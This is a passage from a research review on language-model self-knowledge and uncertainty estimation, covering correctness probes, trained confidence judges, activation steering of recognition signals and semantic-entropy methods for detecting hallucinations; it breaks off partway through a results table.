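- Train a probe on the model's activations in the usual way and measure its AUROC.
- Give the same questions to sBERT, a small text encoder with 22.7 million parameters. It can represent the topic and type of a question but holds very little factual knowledge.
- Train a second predictor, of the same design, on sBERT's output. Its task is still to predict whether the *large* model will answer correctly.
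- Treat the second predictor's AUROC as the question-side share, which they call the *Approximate Question-side Effect*. Subtract it from the first AUROC, and count what is left as the model's awareness of its own knowledge.

They also repeated the test with some shortcuts removed, either by dropping questions with two options or by training on some topics and testing on others. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. ParaRel covers simple facts, HotpotQA has questions that combine facts, and Explain has prompts to explain a person, place or work.

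| Question set | Probe AUROC | Question-side AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| HotpotQA | 0.806 | 0.684 | 0.122 |
| HotpotQA, no two-option questions | 0.732 | 0.554 | 0.178 |
| Explain | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

The question-side predictor accounts for about 84% of the probe's advantage over chance (an AUROC of 0.5) on ParaRel, 60% on HotpotQA and 56% on Explain. These percentages are calculated from the table. Elsewhere the paper gives HotpotQA's question-side AUROC as 0.701, which would make its share 66%. Earlier work had reported AUROCs above 0.80 on datasets like these. Across six datasets, sBERT alone reached between 0.67 and 0.83.

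Removing the shortcuts lowers the probe's score, but on ParaRel and HotpotQA the part of the score that sBERT can't explain gets bigger. So there is a modest signal from the model itself. On the Explain dataset, which needs long answers, little of that signal remains when the topic changes.

The subtraction is rough because AUROCs aren't additive and the method attributes any information the two predictors share to the question. If a model fails on obscure people, for example, their obscurity shows in both the question and the model's uncertainty, and the method counts it only toward the question. But sBERT is also a weak text encoder. The OpenAI encoder used by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues might have explained more, since classifiers built on it beat their probe on trivia.

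Much of the objection doesn't apply to their city questions, because these all have the same form and topic. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.84 on them, against 0.68 for the assessor. But this doesn't show that the probe detects stored facts, because the city questions differ largely in how well known the city is. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct birth-year answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one of its highest-scoring wrong answers put A. A. Milne's birth ten years too late. A direction that partly measured fame would produce this pattern.

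Other work also suggests that much of what predictors learn is not specific to the model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a predictor on several models' records of right and wrong answers. It worked on models outside that group, and generalized better to them than to new datasets. Moran and Whiting found that stated confidence also reflects difficulty that models share. According to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), most studies that report successful correctness probes do not control for problem difficulty.

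*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe that read the activations 48 tokens into the model's reasoning, before any answer appeared. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for surface features of the text. But in a test built around difficulty, a baseline using features of the question predicted about as well across questions. The activations still carried a signal that separated two answers to the same question. A question-only probe can't use that signal, because the two attempts have not yet diverged at the end of the question.

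### What ten models learned about their own accuracy

A probe on an unchanged model can detect only information already in the model's internal states. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, instead trained ten small open models, from Llama 2 7B to Qwen3.5 9B, to predict their own accuracy, then examined what those predictions tracked.

Yax and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with four or ten options on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered directly, without written reasoning, so the probability a model gave the correct letter was its exact success rate on that question, with no sampling needed. The researchers also computed *output consistency*, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are on one option, whether or not it is the right one. It is 1 − H / log M, where H is the entropy of the probabilities (a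 measure of how spread out they are) and M is the number of options. An even spread gives 0 and total certainty gives 1. Output consistency serves the same purpose as sample agreement but is computed from the probabilities instead of repeated answers.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right, but if the option is wrong, the accuracy is 0.01 and the answer is a consistent error.

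Before training, the models stated their chance of being right as a percentage, and its correlation with their true accuracy was 0.04. Yax and colleagues then added a probe at the last layer and a small set of adjustable weights throughout the network, and trained both to match the original model's accuracy. The test questions came from categories absent from training. For medicine, the models trained on 18 specialties and were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin disease. The correlation rose to 0.73, with increases for every model and dataset.

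Some of that increase may come from the change of format, because the first figure is a number the model wrote and the second is a reading from a trained probe. The trained copies also lost the ability to answer questions, so each is a separate judge made from the original model.

#### The U-shaped plot

Yax and colleagues plotted trained confidence against true accuracy for each test question. For Qwen3.5 9B on medical questions, the points form a U instead of the rising straight line they would form if the judge had learned to predict accuracy.

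On questions where the model reliably picks the correct option, its confidence is high, as it should be. Where it spreads its probability over several options, its confidence is lower, slightly below its true accuracy. Where it almost never picks the correct option, its confidence rises again on many questions, which are the consistent errors. Its confidence also never drops below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options, although it does far worse than guessing on many questions.

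The same confidence scores have a nearly linear relationship with output consistency, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy. The judge had mostly learned to predict how consistently the model gave the same answer. Its scores still correlated well with accuracy because the model's consistent answers were mostly right.

The result reversed on arithmetic, where confidence followed accuracy almost perfectly (0.99) and consistency less closely (0.84). The test questions multiplied a number by a single digit, and the training questions included harder multiplications as well as additions and subtractions of the same size, so the test was close to what the judge had seen.

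#### Near the training data and far from it

To check that explanation, Yax and colleagues tested every trained judge on all five versions of the datasets. Judges trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Judges trained on science or medicine tracked consistency on every dataset.

They then used a separate model that places similar texts close together to measure how far each of 38,581 test questions lay from its 100 nearest training questions. The further away a question was, the more the confidence resembled consistency and the less it resembled accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

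The judges learned to recognize consistency early in training. On science and medicine, they learned to recognize accuracy later, and only for the training questions.

The probe sat at the end of the network, just before the option probabilities are produced, so it could have read consistency straight from the output. Yax and colleagues retrained everything with the probe in the middle. The overall correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but the confidence still followed consistency. The advantage for accuracy on arithmetic mostly disappeared.

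They compare the signal that tracks accuracy to an outside observer who has learned the model's strong and weak subjects by watching its results. The signal that tracks consistency is closer to the model examining its own state. Seo and colleagues' question-side share resembles the outside observer, and it also weakens on new topics. The consistency signal carries over to new topics, but a model can give a false answer as consistently as a true one. Koriat gives a similar explanation for why people are sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

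These findings come from small models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning, so they may not hold for large models that reason before answering.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, are more optimistic about training. They make many slightly altered copies of a small model, reward those whose "yes" or "no" about knowing an answer matches the result when asked separately, and move the model towards the better copies. Before training, Qwen2.5 3B said yes to about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. Afterwards the figures were 71% and 31%. (These are calculated from the published rates.)

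The improvement extended to other datasets and languages, and to invented facts that the model had learned from made-up texts but had never been trained to judge itself on. This is evidence against the idea that training only teaches a model which trivia topics it is good at. It doesn't rule out consistency as an explanation, because a model that has learned an invented fact will also give it consistently.

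### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can find information that is missing from a model's stated confidence. On TriviaQA, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.80, while the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance. The probe learned from thousands of labelled answers which combination of activations predicts success. Nothing in the experiment would have led the model to combine them that way.

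Activations contain a lot of information that doesn't affect what the model does next, such as the length of the prompt. Prompt length predicts success at programming tasks to some extent, so *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* includes a version of its probe with the effect of length removed. Without such a step, a probe might predict success by reading prompt length, which wouldn't show that the model judges its own ability.

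Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that some models replied "I don't know" even when the prompt pressed for an answer, and that these questions scored lowest on the correctness direction, below those the models answered wrongly. Whatever the direction measures may cause the model to decline, but an unfamiliar name could also separately cause both the low score and the refusal. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* notes earlier criticism that the signals found by correctness probes "resist causal use". To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to change the activations and see whether the model's answers and refusals change too.

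## Changing what a model recognises or knows

Familiarity and recall usually go together. A model's training data contains more about famous people, so the model recognises their names and also knows more facts about them. Correlations across ordinary questions therefore can't show whether a confidence judgment depends on familiarity or recall. An experiment can separate them by changing one and holding the other fixed. If an unknown name is made to look familiar and the model becomes more willing to answer, the judgment depends on familiarity, because the model still has nothing to recall. If a model learns new answers and its confidence doesn't rise, the judgment isn't tracking recall.

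Schwartz and Metcalfe made cue words more familiar to people without making the answers easier to recall. With a language model, researchers can also add numbers to its activations, retrain its weights or put extra text in the prompt. Most of these interventions affect more than one thing, so the results depend on what else changed.

### Signals for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a recognition signal in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open model. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction, or *latent*, often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a sentiment or a topic.

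They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and tested the model on facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. They scored each latent by how often it was active on known names minus how often it was active on unknown ones, so a latent active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown names would score 0.85. They kept the latents whose lowest score across the four kinds of name was highest, which ruled out latents that worked only for basketball players, for example. The highest-scoring latents were in the middle layers.

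The top "known" latent in the smaller model was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the top "unknown" latent was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues then added each latent's direction to the activations of the chat version of the model while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Boosting the unknown latent made the smaller model decline almost every time, while boosting the known latent reduced refusals only slightly. They also altered the weights so that no part of the model could write to the unknown latent's direction, and refusals dropped sharply.

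Boosting the known latent is the cleaner test of familiarity. The model normally declines to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but it made up an answer when the known latent was boosted. There was no fact to recall in either case, so only the recognition signal had changed. However, the effect over 100 questions was small, which suggests that this signal is one influence among several.

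Boosting the unknown latent also changes recall. A model's attention heads move information between tokens, and some carry facts from a name to the end of the question. The boost made these heads attend less to the name. It was also about twice the size of the activations, which may put the model in a state it never reaches normally. Altering the weights does not require such a boost, so that result is better evidence that the model uses the signal when it declines to answer. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

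Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features that are easier to interpret, traced which features influenced which on a given prompt, and checked the result by changing the original model. For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but it answered "Sacramento" when they replaced its "Texas" features with "California" features.

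Researchers found that the model they studied declines by default to answer questions about people and things, and that features responding to a known name switch this default off. This mechanism can misfire and cause false answers. For example, if a model recognises a band but has never read where it first played, the band's name can still switch off the default, and the model then gives the most plausible venue.

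Ferrando and colleagues' labels have the same limitation, because a name counted as "known" if the model got two facts about it right, regardless of what the model was asked next. If the signal is about names rather than facts, that would help explain why GPT-4o's confidence followed the fame of a question's subject more closely than whether the model had the fact.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their published cases are the successes. Both studies also measured whether a model declined to answer. They show that recognition affects whether a model answers, but this effect may not carry over fully to the confidence a model states as a percentage.

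### Recognising invented names

Models sometimes claim to recognise names that researchers made up. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three commercial models the names of 995 public figures and matched control names, one at a time. They asked each model to report whether it recognised a specific real person and told it not to guess.

| Share of names the model claimed to recognise | Public figures | Invented names |
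|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 19.9% |

Some of the invented names may belong to real people, because Wang and Song only ruled out names of people with entries in ten or more Wikipedia-type projects. The difference between models is harder to explain that way. Claude claimed to recognise about a quarter as many invented names as Gemini, but missed 6% more of the public figures.

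The false recognition didn't necessarily lead to false answers. In a second test, the models read short texts about a named person and had to label the person's occupation, age and country, or reply that the text didn't give it. Gemini claimed to know a fifth of the invented names, yet it never filled in these details when the text omitted them. GPT-5.6 Luna did so for famous names, supplying the remembered occupation in 17% of cases, but never for the 14 public figures it hadn't recognised. This is another case in which a recognised name made a model less likely to reply that it couldn't tell, though here the model used a real fact against its instructions rather than recalling a false one.

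### Teaching a model new facts

The opposite experiment changes what a model knows and checks whether its judgment of what it knows changes to match. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with seven open models from 2024 in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*. They measure "feeling of knowing" by showing the model only the question, asking whether it can answer correctly, and dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They check this score against whether the model's answer at temperature zero is right.

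They first trained the models on factual questions and answers in the usual way. The table shows each figure before and after training, calculated from the published changes.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of the question-only judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 → 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 → 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 → 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 → 0.682 |
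| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 → 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 → 0.793 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 → 0.634 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, and discrimination fell in all but the 14B model. The drop in discrimination was large only in the 3B model, and the two smallest models were close to chance to begin with, so the main evidence is the consistent direction of the change. A separate run with the six Qwen models gave the same pattern, again with the 14B model as the only exception.

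If the models' judgment had only lagged behind their new knowledge, they should have more often judged that they didn't know answers they had just learned. The 7B model did this. Before training, it judged that it didn't know the answer to 20% of the questions it got right, and afterwards to 39%. But the 32B model changed in the opposite direction. Before training, it judged that it knew the answer to 62% of the questions it got wrong, and afterwards to 73%. A lag can't be the whole explanation, and training may also have damaged the judgment.

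A heavier round of training on 5,000 trivia questions raised accuracy on those questions from 68% to 87%, but accuracy on new questions fell from 67% to 55%, and the model judged almost every question answerable. Fu and colleagues then tried a gentler method. The model wrote its own answers, and they corrected the wrong part of each one and trained the model on that part alone. Accuracy on new questions held steady at about 68%, but discrimination still worsened, with the AUROC falling from 0.688 to 0.603.

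They also tested MEMIT, an editing method that writes facts directly into the weights without ordinary training. After one edit of 200 facts, accuracy on them rose from 3.5% to 64%, while the AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553. That fall means little, because the model had answered only seven of the 200 correctly before the edit. On 1,000 unrelated trivia questions, accuracy barely changed and the AUROC fell from 0.726 to 0.709.

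Training the judgment directly had the opposite effect. It raised the AUROC in all seven models, while accuracy changed by at most three points in six of them and fell by 14 points in the smallest. So knowledge and judgment can each change without the other. Training a model on the facts first and the judgment second improved both accuracy and AUROC.

#### Keeping the judgment up to date

Fu and colleagues address this by saving several versions of the model as it learns and training one judgment on all of them. The same question may be labelled "no" for an early version and "yes" for a later one, so memorising which questions are hard isn't enough. On Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the AUROC on new questions from 0.603 to 0.770. A last stage, which rewards the model for answering when it can and explaining why when it can't, raised it to 0.809. An existing method reached 0.810 on the original model,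 so the training mostly restored the performance that was possible before the update.

They then gave the model three batches of new facts in a row. A judgment trained after the first batch and not updated had an AUROC of 0.798 after that batch, 0.776 after the second and 0.754 after the third. It kept most of its ability to rank questions, which suggests that much of this ability reflected how hard the questions were rather than what the model currently knew. Its threshold became much less reliable. After the first batch, it classified 46% of the questions the model got wrong as known, and after the third, 75%. A judgment retrained after each batch kept an AUROC of about 0.80 and classified only 20% of the questions the model got wrong as known.

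#### Where the judgment appears in the network

To find where the judgment forms, Fu and colleagues scrambled the subject of a question, which disrupted the yes-or-no reply. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see where the reply recovered. In Qwen2.5 7B, recovery peaked at layers 20–21 of 28. The peak stayed there for six wordings of the prompt on 40 questions, and was similarly late in Qwen models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Earlier work on other models had placed factual associations about a third of the way through the layers.

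We would expect a late peak for almost any yes-or-no reply, because a model prepares its next word in its later layers. A comparison with a yes-or-no question unrelated to knowledge would help to distinguish the judgment from the preparation of a reply. The late signal also appeared whether or not the model's judgment was correct. In a second, more useful check within the same model, training on facts mostly changed the early and middle layers, while training on the judgment mostly changed the late ones. Fu and colleagues don't claim to have found a unique location for the judgment.

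### Confidence in answers that are always wrong

Fu and colleagues also tested what their trained judgment responds to. They sampled 16 answers from the model to each of 5,000 trivia questions and kept the 1,149 questions on which all 16 were wrong. The model's success rate on these is close to zero, so a good judgment made from the question alone should be close to zero too. They sorted the questions by how often the model gave its most common wrong answer.

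| Share of samples giving the most common wrong answer | Average confidence | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 0.41 | 840 |
| 20–40% | 0.49 | 178 |
| 40–60% | 0.57 | 71 |
| 60–80% | 0.59 | 29 |
| Over 80% | 0.81 | 31 |

Confidence rose with consistency even though the model was never right. This supports Yax and colleagues' finding that trained judges mostly learn to predict how consistently a model answers. The relationship is weak for individual questions (a rank correlation of 0.24), and the figure of 0.81 comes from only 31 questions. Some of those 31 may have faulty answer keys, since a model that gives the same "wrong" answer 16 times is sometimes right. Faulty keys would inflate the last row, but they are less likely to explain the rise across the other rows.

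In a second test, they put short texts in front of 1,460 questions, leaving out any text that contained the answer.

| Text before the question | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 43.6% |
| Related sentences, correct | 0.677 | 51.0% |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 0.772 | 39.7% |

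Most of the 0.49 gap in confidence between related and unrelated words comes from the unrelated words lowering confidence, so the gap is not evidence of a large familiarity effect. Related words raised confidence by 0.075 and accuracy by 7 points, so that increase in confidence was about right. Confidence moved without recall most clearly with unrelated words, which cut confidence by 0.415 while accuracy rose slightly, and with incorrect related sentences, which raised confidence by 0.173 while accuracy fell slightly. The judgment therefore responds to whether the surrounding text fits the question, even when the text is false. This resembles Koriat's account, in which people judge by how much comes to mind.

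For a third test, they had the model write solutions to 440 competition maths problems, then asked whether it could solve each problem while showing it more and more of its own solution. The task thus changed gradually from judging a question to judging a finished solution. The AUROC was 0.60 with the question alone, 0.66 with a quarter of the solution, 0.67 with half, 0.74 with three-quarters and 0.91 with all of it. The biggest gain came in the last quarter, which is also where Zhou and colleagues found most of the information that distinguishes right responses from wrong ones.

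In all three tests, Fu and colleagues used the judgment they had trained in Qwen2.5 7B, and they didn't run the tests on the model before training. They point out that they therefore can't tell whether the training created the sensitivity to consistency and context or whether the model already had it.

### Supplying the first token of the answer

People with a name on the tip of their tongue can often produce it after hearing its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried the equivalent on 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They started each model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. Their main results cover only questions whose answer has at least two tokens, so that the first token isn't the whole answer.

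This token corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions. The largest models in each family gained 10–13 percentage points in accuracy and the smallest 15–25. Among the 13 more accurate models, the share of errors corrected stayed between 40% and 50% regardless of size. Starting the reply with a random token lowered accuracy. Calderon and colleagues similarly concluded that leading models have stored most facts and often fail to recall them.

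The cue itself gives information, so anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. Sok and colleagues tested in several ways whether this explained the corrections. First, they let the models reason in writing, without a cue, 16 times per question. Llama 3.1 70B was right at least once on 62% of the questions where the cue had corrected its error, compared with 47% of all the questions it had got wrong. So the model could often reach these answers without the cue, though 16 attempts also allow for some lucky guesses.

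A better test pairs two questions with the same type of answer, such as two cities, and prompts the model on each question with the first token of the correct answer and, separately, with the first token of the other question's answer. It uses only pairs in which the model gave the two first tokens about the same probability. If the cue helped only by narrowing the choices, the model should be equally confident continuing from "P" for Paris and "L" for London. The four models tested were more confident after the correct first token on 60–67% of questions, where chance is 50%.

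A 60–67% preference for the correct start is partial recognition. If the model either recognises the correct start or is equally likely to prefer either one, that preference would mean it recognises the correct start on 20–33% of these questions. The models also followed a wrong start almost as readily as a correct one. Llama 3.1 8B changed its original answer on 74% of questions after the correct cue and 78% after the wrong one. Much of the gain from the cue could therefore be informed guessing, although these questions are hard because Sok and colleagues included only those where the correct start wasn't among the model's own likely candidates.

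In about two-fifths of Llama's errors, the correct start was among its candidates, but it chose another. The cue fixed about half of these. Failed recall is a better explanation for these errors, since the model had already come up with the correct start.

Without the answer, the model could make little use of this. When Llama 3.1 8B tried 36 possible first characters and picked the continuation it was most confident in, it usually preferred its own wrong start to the correct one. So a model that judges from the question alone that it will probably answer wrongly can be right, even if it has stored the fact. The models' uncertainty was also greatest at the first token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the spread of probabilities at that token predicted whether the answer would be right almost as well as the average over the whole answer did. For short factual answers, the first token may therefore provide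 most of the information that a full attempt gives about whether the answer will be right.

### Where stated confidence comes from

The experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* suggest that a model works out its confidence in a finished answer from the answer itself, rather than carrying it over from its judgment of the question. The prompt contained a question, the answer Gemma 3 27B had given, a line break and a request for a confidence rating. The researchers extracted a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence cases and added it at different tokens. Adding it at the line break after the answer raised or lowered the rating, with the strongest effect at layers 21–25. Adding it at the last token before the rating also changed the rating, but only from around layer 30. Adding it just before the answer, or one token after the line break, had no effect.

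They then copied the activations at the line break from one question to another. Copying activations from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the second question's rating, although its question and answer hadn't changed. Swaps between two high-confidence questions didn't have this effect, so the activations carried information about confidence and not just the content of an answer.

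Researchers traced where the rating comes from by blocking connections between tokens. Blocking the final token from reading the question or the answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than blocking it from reading an irrelevant token. Blocking it from reading the line break changed the rating in about 21%. The model seems to assess its answer as soon as it finishes writing it, before any request for a rating, and to retrieve that assessment later.

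That assessment reflects more than how likely the words were. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The researchers could also read confidence from tokens where changing the activations did nothing, which shows that a probe can find information the model doesn't use there. They describe the route through the line break as the main one but not the only one. Restoring the line break after scrambling the answer brought back only part of the original rating.

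### Whether confidence affects what the model does

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether models use their confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B first had to answer 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each, and the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or topic did.

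To test for a causal effect, the researchers pushed Gemma's activations towards high or low confidence at the last token before the answer. The pushes were at most 6% of the size of the activations, much smaller than those of Ferrando and colleagues. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, while accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell only from 59% to 54%. The pushes changed how readily the model answered, but there is no sign that they improved its knowledge.

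One weakness is that the direction came from the abstention task, by contrasting cases in which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with cases in which it barely did. Such a direction should affect abstention almost by definition, whether or not it represents confidence in general. The study's analysis attributes 67% of the effect to shifts in the probabilities of the options and 26% to a change in the rule for turning confidence into a choice, but it relies on the same probabilities.

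The signal in this experiment also depends on more than the question. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, the activations contained almost no information about the model's later confidence. Just before the answer, when the model had seen the options but hadn't chosen one, the activations explained 58% of the variation in the probability-based measure and 39% in stated confidence.

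In all four models, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after accounting for the probability of the chosen option, although it was worse than that probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. A signal can therefore influence what a model does without being the most accurate one available. In Gemma, once the researchers had accounted for both kinds of confidence, the remaining information about correctness in the activations predicted abstention no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.51). Gemma's choice to answer or abstain followed its confidence, even when it was unsure on a question it would have got right or sure on one it got wrong.

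## Agreement across repeated answers

Measuring sample agreement takes several answers to the same question and a reliable way to tell which of them mean the same thing.

### From ten answers to a score

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, describe a procedure with three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Researchers usually draw between 5 and 20.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing in one group. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, and a small language model trained to judge implication checks both directions.
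3. Calculate a score from the sizes of the groups. One option is the share of answers in the largest group. Another is the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers. The entropy is 0 when all the answers fall in one group, and it rises as they spread over more groups.

Entropy over groups of answers that share a meaning is called *semantic entropy*. The small model that groups the answers is also given the question, because "Paris" on its own doesn't imply "The capital of France is Paris". Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of its groupings by hand and found it was right on 93% of trivia answers and 96% of answers about a passage.

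Suppose a model answers the Boardwalk question ten times. Five answers name Oasis, each in different words ("Oasis", "It was Oasis", "The band was Oasis", "Oasis did" and "That was Oasis"). Three are "The Stone Roses" and two are "Happy Mondays", always in those words.

| | Grouped by wording | Grouped by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Oasis | five groups of 1 | one group of 5 |
| The Stone Roses | one group of 3 | one group of 3 |
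| Happy Mondays | one group of 2 | one group of 2 |
| **Largest group** | The Stone Roses, 0.3 | Oasis, 0.5 |
| **Entropy** | 1.83 | 1.03 |

Grouping answers by wording picks the wrong one as the most common, because the model named Oasis most often but worded it differently each time. It also overstates the model's uncertainty. If all ten answers had been different phrasings of Oasis, grouping by wording would give an entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, while grouping by meaning would give 0.

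The entropy can change while the largest share stays the same. If the five answers that weren't Oasis had named five different bands, the largest share would still be 0.5, but the entropy by meaning would rise from 1.03 to 1.50.

The entropy describes the whole set of answers, so every answer to the question gets the same score. In that respect it is like a question-only judgment, though computing it takes ten attempts. The share of the ten answers that fall in a given answer's group can differ between answers to the same question (here 0.5 for Oasis and 0.3 for The Stone Roses), so it can rank them.

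### How the method developed

Agreement between repeated answers was first used to improve accuracy. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) had models write several chains of reasoning for each problem and took the most common final answer. This beat a single chain of reasoning by a wide margin on all four models tested.

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) used agreement to find errors. It compared each sentence in a passage by GPT-3 with other passages GPT-3 had written from the same prompt. On 238 passages, mostly about individual people, it detected false sentences better than the other methods tested, including some that used token probabilities. The most accurate version had a language model make every comparison, which took a lot of computation.

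Kuhn and colleagues had introduced semantic entropy for short answers a month earlier. On trivia questions, it was better than P(True) at predicting whether a 30-billion-parameter model was right, and its lead grew with model size. Fewer than 20 samples were often enough.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the method more widely, with ten samples per question and 30 combinations of task and model. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. A version that counts the answers in each group instead of using token probabilities did about as well.

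Their P(True) prompt also listed sampled answers as "brainstormed" alternatives, as one of Kadavath and colleagues' prompts did. So both methods used repeated answers, and counting them worked better than showing them to the model. The models were from 2023, though, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size.

Long answers are harder to compare, since one biography of a person may describe the family and another the career. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into separate claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured agreement on the answers. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared several such methods. Checking how many of the other sampled responses imply a claim worked as well as or better than more complex methods. Scoring separate claims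 generally worked better than scoring whole sentences.

### Which answers count as the same

Mistakes in grouping answers directly affect the score. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some of a model's sampled answers gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service as 1998, and others gave it as 1 October 1998. The grouping step put the year and the full date in separate groups, so the model looked uncertain even though its answers were consistent and correct.

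Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured how often the standard comparison tools make such mistakes. They rated 1,000 pairs of answers for each kind of mistake:

- A general text-similarity model gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that were identical except for a changed key fact, and which therefore contradicted each other.
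- Similarity between the language model's own activations was 0.87 for contradictory pairs with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital."
- A model that judges implication gave only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers when one was much longer than the other, for example a three-word reply naming Paris and a full sentence naming it as the French capital.

The similarity measures therefore merge answers that disagree, which hides errors, while the implication model splits answers that agree, which raises false alarms.

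Hoche and colleagues trained a new model to compare answers, using sampled answers marked right or wrong. The marks show which answers match, because two right answers to the same question must mean the same thing and a right answer can't mean the same thing as a wrong one. Using the new model in existing agreement methods improved results in 120 of 126 tests. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method.

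The training pairs never include two matching wrong answers, so the new model could have learned to recognise right answers instead of matching ones. Hoche and colleagues report that it groups matching answers whether or not they are right. If so, better grouping improves the measurement of agreement but can't help identify a wrong answer that the answering model keeps repeating.

### Compared with checks on a single answer

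*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) compares agreement across repeated answers with two kinds of check on a single answer. One kind uses token probabilities, including P(True). The other has a language model rate the answer, either the model that wrote it or a different one. The table gives the AUROC of the best method of each kind.

| Questions | Model | Agreement | Token probabilities | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
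| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| PopQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| PopQA | GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| PopQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Across the two question sets in the table and two others, agreement beat token probabilities in 6 of 12 comparisons and lost in the other 6. For Llama, the judge did best on both sets in the table, and the best judge there was GPT-4o, a stronger model. Chauhan chose the best method of each kind on the same questions used for the scores, which makes all three kinds look slightly better than they would on new questions.

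An alternative that needs less computation uses only the start of one answer. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, skip openings such as "Answer:" and take the 100 most likely options for the first token that carries part of the answer. They rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, compute the entropy H, and define *first-token confidence* as 1 − H / ln 100. If the options for the Boardwalk answer have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as in the earlier temperature example, H is 0.90 and the confidence is 0.80.

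They compared this with agreement across ten sampled answers, testing three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two sets.

| AUROC | First-token confidence | Agreement by meaning | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
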